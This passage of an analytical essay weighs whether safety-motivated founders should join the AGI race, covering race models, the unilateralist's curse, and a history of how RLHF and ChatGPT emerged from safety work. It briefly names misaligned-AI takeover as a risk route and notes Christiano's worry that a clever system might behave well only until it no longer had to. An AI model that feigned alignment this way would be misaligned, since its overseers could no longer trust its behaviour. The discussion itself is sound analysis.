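Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject, on broader grounds, the view that a state, usually the United States, should race to AGI out of national self-interest. They concede that frontier work may help safety research.

But if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it. Racing also draws people and computing power away from safety. And much safety research consists of finding out whether a system is dangerous, which is of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping. All of this applies to companies as much as to countries.

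Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that alignment solves only part of the problem. They list five routes to catastrophe: takeover by misaligned AI, deliberate misuse, preventive war, a build-up of smaller disruptions until society collapses, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that do what each user asks. Aligning the AI removes only the first. Preventing the others requires laws, agreements and new institutions, which take time, and public debate, which is difficult when developers keep their work secret. A company that is safer only because it is better at alignment may therefore overestimate r − s. If half of a 30% risk comes from misalignment and the company halves that part, s is 22.5%, not 15%.

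Other parts of their case concern states alone. They warn that AI could destabilize nuclear deterrence by finding hidden missile submarines or shortening the time for decisions in a crisis. A company can contribute to that danger, but it has no missiles of its own. They also deny that there was a race to AGI when they wrote in 2025, pointing to low government investment in frontier systems, openly available models, and researchers who still moved between countries and companies. In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wrote in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that they still saw no clear sign that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. That may be right about the two countries, but it would be odd to say that there was no race between OpenAI and DeepMind, since they were bidding for the same researchers on the morning of OpenAI's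 launch.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if it is certain that its opponent will race no matter what. They argue that such certainty is unrealistic, and that a country that holds back makes its opponent less likely to race. Worried founders, however, think they face exactly such an opponent. The argument is plausible for a government that can offer treaties and threaten sanctions, but much less so for a few people deciding whether to start a company. Google, for example, probably wouldn't have slowed down in 2015 if OpenAI hadn't been founded.

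Some people treat the danger as a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could spend part of it on safety when safety mattered most. The leader in the *Racing to the Precipice* model does this when everyone's skill is public. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes China wouldn't attack first and the American government would want to spend its lead on safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so. A safety-motivated company is more likely than most governments to want to spend a lead this way, but it usually doesn't have one. If it starts from behind and catches up, it eliminates another developer's lead before gaining its own.

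### What the models leave out

The developers in these models mostly compete. Real developers also copy each other, make agreements, obey laws and invent precautions that improve their products, and any of these could make it more worthwhile for a careful developer to join the race.

One experiment gives some idea of how competitors influence each other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses the choices of 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after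 that had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their main predictions in advance, expecting more safe choices with a 90% maximum than with 60%, and more unsafe ones from people with a taste for risk. Neither prediction held. Exploring the data afterwards, they found that the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made one, and that players were more likely to switch to safe development if their opponent had chosen it. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though the statistical significance of this result depended on how the researchers set up the analysis.

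If companies behave like these players, a careful entrant could make a rival safer by setting an example, but more reckless by overtaking it. However, the researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so the patterns need a fresh test. In the game, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

An entrant that sets a good example lowers r in the entry test. With the original numbers, suppose the rival copies enough of the entrant's precautions to cut its own risk by two points. The rival wins three times in four, so this removes another 1.5 points from the total, and entry is now worthwhile if the faster race adds less than four points. An entrant with a small chance of winning may do most of its good this way. Rendall and colleagues argue similarly that countries should collaborate on safety research, since it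 would help whoever deployed first. But only precautions the rival would not have adopted anyway count towards the gain, and rivals can copy more than precautions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a competitor can train its own model on a leader's answers or steal the leader's model outright. By most accounts, AI companies reach only the second or third of five levels of security, and keeping out a determined state requires the fifth.

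An extra developer makes an agreement harder to reach, because there is one more party to persuade and watch. The newcomer could still help if it is the one most willing to sign. Anthropic's conditional offer to pause, for example, would mean nothing from a company with no frontier models. The offer does no good, though, unless other developers accept it.

Regulation could change the race more than one developer's example can. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if developers lose more by breaking a safety agreement than by keeping it, careful developers gain a competitive advantage rather than a disadvantage. A minimum standard would lower r. It would also limit d, because no developer could lawfully skip the standard to move faster. A careful company can make such a law more likely by meeting the standard first, which makes it hard for rivals to tell legislators that it can't be done.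 Once the law is in force, however, the gap between r and s is smaller, which weakens the case for more careful developers to join the race.

Safety work also doesn't always slow a developer down, although it does in *Racing to the Precipice*. A model that reliably follows instructions is both easier to control and more useful. A developer with a better way to train such models could be both safer and more likely to win, and its rivals would want to copy the method for profit. This is about the best argument for entry, but it has two weaknesses. If safer models sell better, rivals have a reason to develop the same methods themselves, so the entrant can take credit only for making them available sooner. More useful models also attract more customers and investment, which speeds up the whole field. Nielsen made this criticism of alignment work at OpenAI and Anthropic. In the entry test, such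 work lowers r and raises d, and only evidence about actual companies can show which has changed more.

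## Why do well-meaning people acting alone go ahead too often?

A founder who applies the entry test has to guess most of the numbers in it. Suppose twenty worried people each guess whether a new AGI company would lower the total risk, and it wouldn't. Even if all twenty are sensible and honest, a few will probably be too optimistic, and those few will start companies. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic of them determines whether anyone acts, so harmful acts happen too often.

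One of their examples resembles the reasoning behind several AI companies. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could start an enormously explosive chain reaction. He decided to tell nobody, and other physicists who noticed this may have done the same. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. By this account, that started Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Bostrom and colleagues think it is too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak. They are surer that Thomas Austin was wrong to import a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so, but it took only one who thought a few rabbits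 would do little harm.

### How ten careful people go wrong

In the model, each of n people wants to act only if the act would do more good than harm. Each person's estimate of the act's value is the true value plus a random error. If each would wrongly act with probability p, and their errors are independent, the chance that they all hold back is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one person acts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

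Suppose the true value is −1, so the act is harmful, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A person acts if their error is above 1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that someone acts is about 50% with four people, 58% with five, and 82% with ten.

Each person in this example wants what is best for everyone, gets the answer right 84% of the time, and is as likely to be too gloomy as too hopeful. If the ten acted on the average of their estimates, they would go wrong less than one time in a thousand. But when one overly hopeful person can act alone, the others' gloomier estimates can't offset the mistake. Excessive caution does much less damage. If the act were worth +1 and five people could do it, it would fail to happen only if all five misjudged it, a chance of about one in 10,000.

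### Lifting the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for people acting for the common good in a group where any member can go ahead or block the others alone. Under this principle, they should become less likely to act alone, by enough to remove the group's tendency to act this way too often.

The most obvious remedy is to share information before deciding, but this often falls short because talking takes time, people may not know who else could act, and fully informed people can still disagree. Axios quotes a September 2026 essay in which Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". A public judgement like this can help rivals correct their own, but each company still decides how fast to scale.

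Someone who can't consult the others can reason that their own decision matters only if everyone else holds back. In that case the others have probably all judged the act harmful, which is evidence that it is. So it makes sense to act only if one's estimate of the act's value exceeds a threshold above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, when good and bad acts are equally common and the errors are as before, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. If four people use a threshold of 1, the chance that at least one of them carries out an act worth −1 falls from 50% to 9%. But they also miss more good opportunities. The chance that nobody carries out an act worth +1 rises from less than 0.1% to about 6%.

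*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes this reasoning further. Suppose five people each form a favourable or unfavourable impression of the act, each impression is right 75% of the time, and everyone follows their own. Someone with a favourable impression can infer that, if nobody else acts, the other four had unfavourable ones. The chance that the act is good would then be less than 4%, so he should hold back. But if everyone reasons this way and always holds back, their inaction is no evidence of their impressions, and he should trust his own after all.

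People can escape this loop by acting on a favourable impression only some of the time. For 15 people who consider both kinds of mistake equally bad, the essay puts the right frequency at about 15%. By the same formulas, at least one of them would then carry out a harmful act 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they all followed their impressions. A majority vote would approve it less than 2% of the time. A vote is also more practical, since founders are unlikely to make the decision at random.

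That is close to the last remedy Bostrom and colleagues suggest, which is to leave the decision to the group while keeping one's own opinion. Their slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". People can obey a law or custom that already settles the question, or press for a majority vote. If no vote is possible, they can choose to act only if they think a majority would approve. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They resumed after scientists agreed on safety guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

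The result of a vote depends on who takes part. If only those capable of acting can vote, the vote excludes people who thought the act was a bad idea and so never acquired the means to do it. A vote among AGI companies would exclude MIRI for this reason. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone the act would affect, which would partly answer Coxon's objection to companies making this gamble on their own. Obeying national law doesn't solve the problem if the effects cross borders, because the country most favourable to the act can then allow it for everyone.

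### How well AGI fits

Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on *Racing to the Precipice*, accepts the argument in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) but thinks that society often contains the damage. He says a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly send it to the next stage, because drug development has many later stages for finding dangers. Markets even benefit from overconfident entrepreneurs, since most fail but a few build something useful. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he names future AI as an example of all three. Investors can afford to back twenty hopeful founders if nineteen failures cost only money, but that approach is much less suitable for a product whose failure could kill everyone.

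One difference between AGI and the model is that the model assumes an act is equally good or bad whoever does it, while a safety-motivated developer believes it matters who builds AGI. The error that matters is then the developer's misjudgment of its own safety. Founders who are more careful than their rivals are more likely to enter, but so are founders who overrate their own care, and they can't easily tell which they are. The curse is weak if founders differ mainly in how careful they are, and strong if they differ mainly in how accurately they judge their own care.

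Building AGI also takes money, staff and computing power, so nobody can do it alone. A founder cannot proceed if every investor refuses, but each investor can withhold only their own money. Suppose a founder needs three backers out of twenty, and each has a 16% chance of wrongly supporting a harmful project. If their errors are independent, at least three will say yes 64% of the time. That is lower than the 97% chance that someone would go ahead if any of the twenty could act alone, but needing three backers still fails to stop most such projects. Requiring a majority to agree would stop almost all of them. Investors who care mainly about profit are an even weaker check, because they may refuse a safe company and fund a dangerous one. Employees can refuse too, but if those who object resign, as Coxon did, the remaining staff will be more favourable to the project on average.

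The founders' errors are also unlikely to be independent, because many founders read the same arguments. If shared influences account for half the variance in each person's errors, the chance that at least one of ten people wrongly acts falls from 82% to 54%. If all ten make exactly the same error, it is 16%, the same as for one person. Correlation therefore weakens the curse considerably if all that matters is whether anyone acts. But if each new company adds to the danger, the number of companies matters too. Ten people who each have a 16% chance of founding a harmful company will found 1.6 of them on average, however correlated their errors are. Correlation only makes it more likely that they will found either none or many.

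Shared errors also weaken the remedies. A reader of another LessWrong essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, imagines a population in which 90% of people get their opinion on a subject from the same guru. Their agreement is hardly better evidence than the guru's opinion alone. A vote among founders who had all learned the replacement argument from one another would have the same weakness. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas point out in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, that if the shared error is optimism, even a single founder is likely to go wrong. They treat that as a separate problem from the curse.

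Most founders of AGI companies have joined a race that somebody else started. DeepMind's founders came closest to the situation in the model, since they had few rivals and could still ask whether anyone should build AGI. A later founder may use the replacement argument, but if somebody else would step in, the founder's choice makes no difference. The choice matters only if nobody else would, and other people's reluctance is then a reason to hold back too. Founders can reply that the others would build something more dangerous, but then they are relying on their own estimate of how much safer they are. Founders who join a race are therefore deciding whether one more company would help, rather than whether anyone should build AGI. The curse still applies because each potential founder makes that decision separately.

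Remedies that correct errors of judgement wouldn't stop the players in Tan's model, who race even though they estimate the danger correctly.

### When the group is wrong

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history offers their principle little support. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries disapproved of them. In the 2013 version, they call it "embarrassing" that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. In the published paper, they use the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was by leaking the Pentagon Papers. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would do harm.

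Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes of lone dissidents better than their failures. Another possibility is that people used to defer to authority far too much, and the curse happened to help by counteracting that deference. If people still defer too much, removing the curse without also reducing their deference could make things worse.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that loyalty and the risk of lawsuits, prison and lost promotions already hold people back from acting alone. It says opponents of an act should argue about its specific harms rather than appeal to a general rule against acting alone. It accepts that fields such as weapons technology need particular caution, but says that people there already understand the dangers and that altruists acting alone are a minor factor. This is a reasonable defence of most dissidents, but AGI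 is close to the opposite of weapons technology as the paper describes it, because experts disagree widely about the danger and several of the people building AGI say they are doing so for everyone's benefit.

The principle should restrain warnings less than it restrains building. One reader of the LessWrong essay put the distinction as "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." A false warning can do harm, but other people can check it and argue back, whereas they may have no chance to correct a misaligned superintelligence. If Coxon had imagined a vote among his colleagues, he might have concluded that he should keep quiet, but Bostrom and his co-authors would let him imagine a wider electorate that included the public, whose lives he thought were at stake.

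Deferring to a group can also do harm when the group's own aims are harmful. The 2013 paper gives the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by pulling out. Society is better off if each boss leaves as soon as he thinks leaving is best, without consulting the others. AI companies that deferred only to each other could likewise keep a dangerous project going because each was reassured by the others' approval.

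The curse applies equally to people who can stop something. If an act is worth +1 and any one of five people can block it, the chance that somebody wrongly blocks it is again 58%. In a Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the goddess Hel agrees to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so he stays. *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* makes the same point about anyone who can shut down a project by objecting.

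If an AGI project would be safe and would save many lives, then of the people able to sabotage it, the one with the most exaggerated fear of it is the most likely to try. Fear of AI is therefore no better a reason to wreck a project alone than to start one alone. But the law already restricts sabotage far more than it restricts founding an AGI company, and a successful saboteur would stop only one of several developers, perhaps for a few months. A single company can do more damage by refusing to join a pause, because the others may not stop unless it does. The company most likely to refuse is the one most confident that it can continue safely.

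## Have safety-minded developers sped up AI?

In the entry test, d stood for the danger that a careful company adds by making everyone hurry, but it had no value assigned. Even a rough estimate requires looking at who built what, when, and the reason they gave.

In *What just happened?*, a history from August 2026, Richard Ngo argues that alignment researchers did much of the work that turned language models into products, usually while calling it safety research. Ngo joined DeepMind's safety team in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he doubts that anyone can calculate that reliably. He criticizes people who set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities, himself included, for doing the opposite and mostly not admitting it. When he reread an old post about the community's silence on AGI companies, he found that he had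 downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

### The case for larger models

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. OpenAI's first, GPT-1, was mainly the work of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever. Dario Amodei pushed to make its successors much bigger. Around 2018 he wrote a long internal document, never released, on what he called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, roughly that existing methods would keep improving if given enough computing power.

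His safety argument was that people would need to teach an AI their values by talking to it, and the models of the time couldn't converse well enough for that. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for a meaningful discussion of human preferences. His colleague Geoffrey Irving, also a safety researcher, later recalled that the team had struggled to get models to follow instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". As Ngo understands it, Paul Christiano, the most influential alignment researcher at OpenAI, opposed this internally.

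The argument for using larger models in safety research had some merit, because researchers can't learn much about teaching values from a model that loses track of a sentence. But the argument sets no upper limit on size, since a larger model will always be better to talk to than the current one.

Amodei then led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips. Ngo believes Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. Ngo joined OpenAI after GPT-3 was finished, so for this period he relies on colleagues' memories and on books by Hao and Sebastian Mallaby.

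Ngo retracted one of his accusations in the comments on his own post. He had written that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even the scaling laws paper, which Amodei's team published before leaving OpenAI. The paper did a lot to persuade academics that AGI was plausible. One reader pointed out that OpenAI had held it back for about six months, and another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it at all. Ngo admitted that he had inferred Amodei's attitude from the fact that Amodei was the senior author. He still found it odd that a paper would come out against the wishes of the person who led the work.

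### Learning from human feedback

A model trained only to predict text will often continue a question with more questions, because that pattern is common in text on the internet. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is one way to fix this. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second one scores highly.

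In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Christiano explains why he worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people judge its actions and train it to act in ways they judged well. He also expected this to fail eventually, because people can't always tell whether an action will turn out well, and a clever enough system might behave well only until it no longer had to. But most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they had no interest in these deeper problems. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people would start trying to fix them.

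Two fixes were already under discussion. Christiano proposed iterated amplification, in which AI assistants help a person judge work that would be too hard to judge alone. Irving proposed debate, in which two models argue in front of a human judge. Both rely on training a model from human judgements, as RLHF does.

Christiano had considered simulating the human feedback with an algorithm, but Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that real people would be more compelling. The first experiments taught simple behaviours in toy environments. The team adapted the method to language models in 2019 and then, by Christiano's account, refined it in a second paper until it seemed ready for production. Some of them later put it into production as InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to do what users asked.

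Ngo says that these papers differ very little from what a far-sighted person trying to maximise capabilities would have done, and that the promised next step more or less never came. The head of Anthropic's scalable-oversight team, which works on supervising AI systems that people can't easily check, replied in the comments. He argued that researchers who got good results from debate needed a simple method to compare it with, or they couldn't tell whether the debating had helped or only the human labels. Most experimental science relies on such comparisons, and the argument justifies the early experiments well. It justifies the later ones less well, because a baseline doesn't have to be ready for customers.

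Readers reminded Ngo that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a harsh critic of OpenAI, had praised the second language-model paper at the time. Yudkowsky liked that the researchers had realised the method would break down if they pushed it too hard, and had measured how far they could go. Ngo conceded that this moved him somewhat towards thinking RLHF had been a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

### ChatGPT and its relatives

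By 2021 John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, was working on WebGPT, which let a GPT model search the internet before answering. The safety argument was that a model able to look things up would be more honest. This argument attracted several researchers who cared about alignment, including William Saunders, who later wrote *Principles for the AGI Race*. But an OpenAI researcher commented on Ngo's post that he had argued with all the people involved and thought the justification was obviously bad.

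ChatGPT came out in November 2022. As Ngo understands it, much of the code came from WebGPT and some of the techniques from InstructGPT. A member of the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT gained users faster than any earlier product and drew many billions of dollars into AI. Ngo can't remember what safety case, if any, the team made for launching it. He expects they thought someone else would do it if they didn't.

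Someone else probably would have. What makes Ngo's history uncomfortable for the builders is who the likeliest candidates were.

At DeepMind, the few people thinking seriously about AGI mostly believed that it would need a body, or at least a simulated one, so they trained agents in virtual worlds and paid little attention to GPT-2. Then Irving arrived from OpenAI. He argued that language already contains what people have learned from living in the world, and he told his colleagues to hurry up. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF and presented as an improvement in alignment. Ngo remembers people at DeepMind saying that language models were a safer road to AGI than agents trained by reinforcement learning. He doubts they meant it, because they went on to train the language models by reinforcement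 learning. That seems harsh, since a person can believe that a system that learned mostly from human writing is safer than one that learned everything by trial and error, and still think it needs some reinforcement learning at the end.

In its first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Anthropic aimed to train a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The paper argued that capable general-purpose models now existed, so researchers had no excuse for not working on alignment directly. Ngo objects that Anthropic had no assistant whose behaviour needed correcting and was inventing one in order to have something to align.

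In 2022 all three companies had a chatbot trained with human feedback, and people worried about AGI had done much of the work at each. If each group believed the others would go ahead anyway, it was partly right, but their combined decisions to go ahead made it true. Ngo calls this a colossal failure of coordination. It is about the worst form of the replacement argument, because these people had often been colleagues of those who would have replaced them.

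### The chatbot that stayed in the laboratory

Anthropic did hold back once, keeping its first Claude model unreleased for months before ChatGPT came out. Amodei has said in an interview that the company feared a release would speed up the race. One of Ngo's readers, who had heard the same from others, wished that someone with less at stake would confirm it. Ngo accepts the story and gives Anthropic credit.

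Anthropic probably gave up a lot by waiting. The same reader thinks that if it had gone first, his grandmother would now be using Claude, and the company would have far more influence over the public and politicians. Waiting delayed the boom by a few months at most, because OpenAI launched its own chatbot in November. This is a strong example for critics of unilateral restraint. It also supports critics of the replacement argument, because one of the two companies that could have started the boom chose not to, so OpenAI could have chosen differently too.

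Anthropic's public statements at that time matched its behaviour. In its 2023 essay on strategy, it said it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up progress, and that it tried to be careful about demonstrating what the most advanced models could do. Many people took this to mean Anthropic would stay just behind the frontier. But its models have been among the most capable in the world since 2024, and it now offers to slow down only if other frontier developers verifiably do the same.

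The reasons for secrecy have also changed. The head of Anthropic's scalable-oversight team says he publishes less than he used to because some of the work is too dull or too closely tied to the company's training methods. Some of it would also make models more valuable commercially, and to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who want to win the commercial race or who worry about helping competitors speed up.

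Ngo complained in August that no employee had publicly resigned over Anthropic's change of strategy. Jacob Coxon resigned the following month, but he objected to the whole gamble of building AGI out of fear of it.

### Did human feedback make the difference?

Safety researchers supplied RLHF, so their influence on ChatGPT's success depends on how much of that success was due to RLHF.

Christiano says RLHF played a fairly small part in ChatGPT's success. In 2022, OpenAI released two similar versions of GPT-3, one trained with supervised learning, in which a model imitates examples of good answers, and another trained with RLHF. He saw a real but modest difference between them. He thinks ChatGPT took off because ordinary users could talk to it directly, anyone could try it, and people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. In his view, supervised training on good conversations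 would have had about the same effect. He guesses "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He would put himself among the top 100 people accelerating AI in those years, but outside the top ten.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, was baffled. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as an extra $10 billion of investment, by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He saw RLHF as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which had been around for a long time without causing anything similar. No other company focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system, he said, not counting Anthropic because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. He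 also remembered people telling him, before ChatGPT, that RLHF would not remove an obstacle to selling AI.

Christiano objected to the arithmetic. If ChatGPT should get credit for $10 billion of investment, then so should the invention of the transformer (the design behind modern language models), Microsoft's decision to back OpenAI, Google's early decision not to scale up, and other causes, and the total credit would be many times the actual investment. He also argued that people would have found out how good language models were anyway, at the latest when GPT-4 came out. Later in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he accepted that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion to a total of $200 billion to $500 billion, an increase of 2% to 5%. He thought this could bring AGI forward by one or two weeks.

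The two men ended up agreeing more about the money than about what it meant. A speedup of a week or two does little harm if the boom was coming regardless, but that estimate is far too low if the shock of ChatGPT made every company race harder from then on.

Ngo thinks Christiano left out the most awkward evidence. When OpenAI announced InstructGPT, it reported that its raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from a GPT-3 with 175 billion. Training on human feedback had apparently improved the answers more than making the model a hundred times bigger.

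This is a striking result, but it answers Christiano only if the larger model had already had supervised training. Ngo says it had, but OpenAI's sentence, as he quotes it, refers only to "GPT-3", and he added the part about supervised training himself. If the comparison was with plain GPT-3, it shows that teaching a model to follow instructions matters enormously, which Christiano doesn't deny. It would be little evidence about whether imitation could have taught the model the same thing. Another researcher, Beth Barnes, pointed out that InstructGPT was trained to please the same sort of raters who then judged it. Ngo first thought this hardly mattered when the gap was a hundredfold. When pressed in the comments, he agreed that it might shrink the gap a lot, and argued instead that Christiano should at least have discussed the result.

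Ngo has two other pieces of evidence. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, did not use RLHF, he says, and became notorious for unhinged replies. And Demis Hassabis, who had expected Sparrow to fail because the method seemed too easy, said afterwards that the raw models weren't much fun to talk to and that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Hassabis had no reason to flatter OpenAI's safety team, and he was admitting that his own prediction had been wrong. His remark is stronger evidence than Sydney, which differed from ChatGPT in many ways.

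Most likely, the boom required some method of making models follow instructions, RLHF was the best one available, and a cruder substitute would have achieved much of the same effect somewhat later. Nobody knows how much later.

### The overhang argument

Christiano also argued that speeding up AI might be good because it could reduce overhang, which is unused potential, such as idle computing power, that could allow a sudden jump in capability later. Suppose nobody makes language models useful for several years. Chips get cheaper in the meantime, and money accumulates elsewhere. When somebody notices what the models can do, companies can scale them up very quickly, leaving less time to study systems that are nearly dangerous. Christiano thinks most useful safety work will happen in that last period, when models are advanced enough to show the failures that matter. He would therefore rather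 the first transformative system cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, since spending would then have less room to increase suddenly.

An invented example shows when starting early would help safety. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when a training run costs $10 billion, and runs now cost $10 million. If companies start early and spending grows about threefold a year, they reach the danger point in six years, and the last tenfold increase takes two years. If they wait three years and then increase spending tenfold each year, they also reach it in year six, but the last tenfold increase takes only one year. In this case, starting early doesn't bring the danger any sooner, and it doubles the time for safety work when that work matters most.

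Now suppose that early success excites investors, so spending grows tenfold a year from the start. The danger point arrives in year three and the last stretch still takes only one year, so the world has lost three years with no benefit.

The argument therefore depends on a later limit on progress that early progress doesn't affect. Ngo complains that safety-minded people have rarely said what that limit is. Some speed up algorithms because they assume chips are the limit, while others encourage investment because they assume algorithms are, so someone is soon working to remove every possible limit. Chip supply was the strongest candidate, but it has attracted heavy investment. Ngo cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. He also recalls Sam Altman telling him in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce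 a possible overhang of computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would create the overhang Altman had said he was worried about.

Altman's inconsistency doesn't refute the overhang argument. One commenter replied that supporters had always admitted that AGI would arrive sooner and had claimed only that progress at each level of ability would be slower than otherwise. That holds even if AI systems start improving their own software without needing new chips, because they would have fewer chips to run on. Another commenter answered that this self-improvement now looks likely to begin in the next two or three years, just when the supply of chips is growing fastest. If so, the people who wanted to use up the overhang chose about the worst time to do it. The head of Anthropic's oversight team defended most of Christiano's reasoning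 but called the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

The answer depends on whether the boom after ChatGPT used up easy gains that would otherwise have come in a rush later, or enlarged the whole industry. A marked slowdown while models were still safe enough to study would support Christiano's view. Continued rapid growth in both chips and capabilities would count against it, though a defender could always say that growth would have been even faster if the boom had started later. Smaller cases might be more informative. More than a year before the practice became common, the independent researcher Janus knew that models do better when asked to reason step by step, and by Ngo's account kept fairly quiet about it. If companies caught up unusually fast once the trick was widely known, that would be a small overhang of the kind Christiano describes.

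### Who holds the records

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a Capabilities Index. Its 2026 table of record-setting models starts the modern period with GPT-4, in March 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set every record since then. OpenAI and Anthropic began as attempts to make AGI safe, and DeepMind, whose founders included Shane Legg, leads Google's AI work.

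The table shows which developers lead, but not how fast AI would have moved without them. A small lead would suggest that they added little speed, and their lead has at times been small. In July 2024 Llama 3.1, a model that Meta gave away, was one point behind Anthropic's best model. A year later xAI's Grok 4 came within a point of OpenAI's best. By comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 24 points apart. But Meta and xAI built their chatbots after ChatGPT had shown that there was a market, and they used methods that the leaders had developed, so the small gaps don't show where they would have been with nobody to follow.

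Hao argues that only OpenAI, with its billionaires, its ideology and Altman's talent for raising money, could have produced the race to build giant models. Ngo, who isn't trying to defend the company, thinks this can't be right, because computing was getting cheaper anyway and someone would eventually have tried. Another of Ngo's readers guesses that the safety community brought AGI forward by two to four years at most. Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks was for ChatGPT alone, so the figures don't strictly conflict, but they allow a wide range of possible effects.

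Any tally of this kind also leaves out the work that people didn't do. Jan Kulveit's research group in Prague spent part of a retreat in early 2023 discussing why language models made poor agents. They talked about giving models space to think, as a person might use a whiteboard, and about the software that could be built around them. They thought both were easy ways to advance capabilities, so they wrote nothing down and went back to theory. Kulveit says the group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, and that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take. His story makes the safety community look better than Ngo's does, but it is less encouraging about restraint, since other people built both things within a couple of years.

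### When safety work itself is the accelerator

The critics discussed so far object that particular projects were capabilities research presented as safety work. Nielsen argues that even honest, successful alignment work speeds up AI, because it makes AI easier to sell.

Nielsen doesn't think the world gets enough safety in return. Nobody knows whether there is a "recipe for ruin", his term for a cheap technology that could end humanity, but if there is, an AI that understands nature deeply enough would probably find it. One company's safeguards don't bind anyone else, and the techniques behind them can even make a rival's unrestricted model cheaper to build. Nielsen thinks the unrestricted model will always be easier to make, because understanding reality is a clear goal and progress can be tested against the world, whereas what an AI should refuse to say is a matter of opinion, and opinions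 change.

Some evidence supports him. The head of Anthropic's oversight team says that many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, and that it is "basically inevitable" that fixing them will help sell AI. *Safetywashing* examined tests that researchers use to measure safety, and a co-author reported in a comment under Ngo's post that scores on about half of them rose closely in step with general ability. Progress on those tests may just be progress in capabilities. But the other half suggests that a researcher who takes Nielsen seriously can choose safety problems that overlap less with capabilities.

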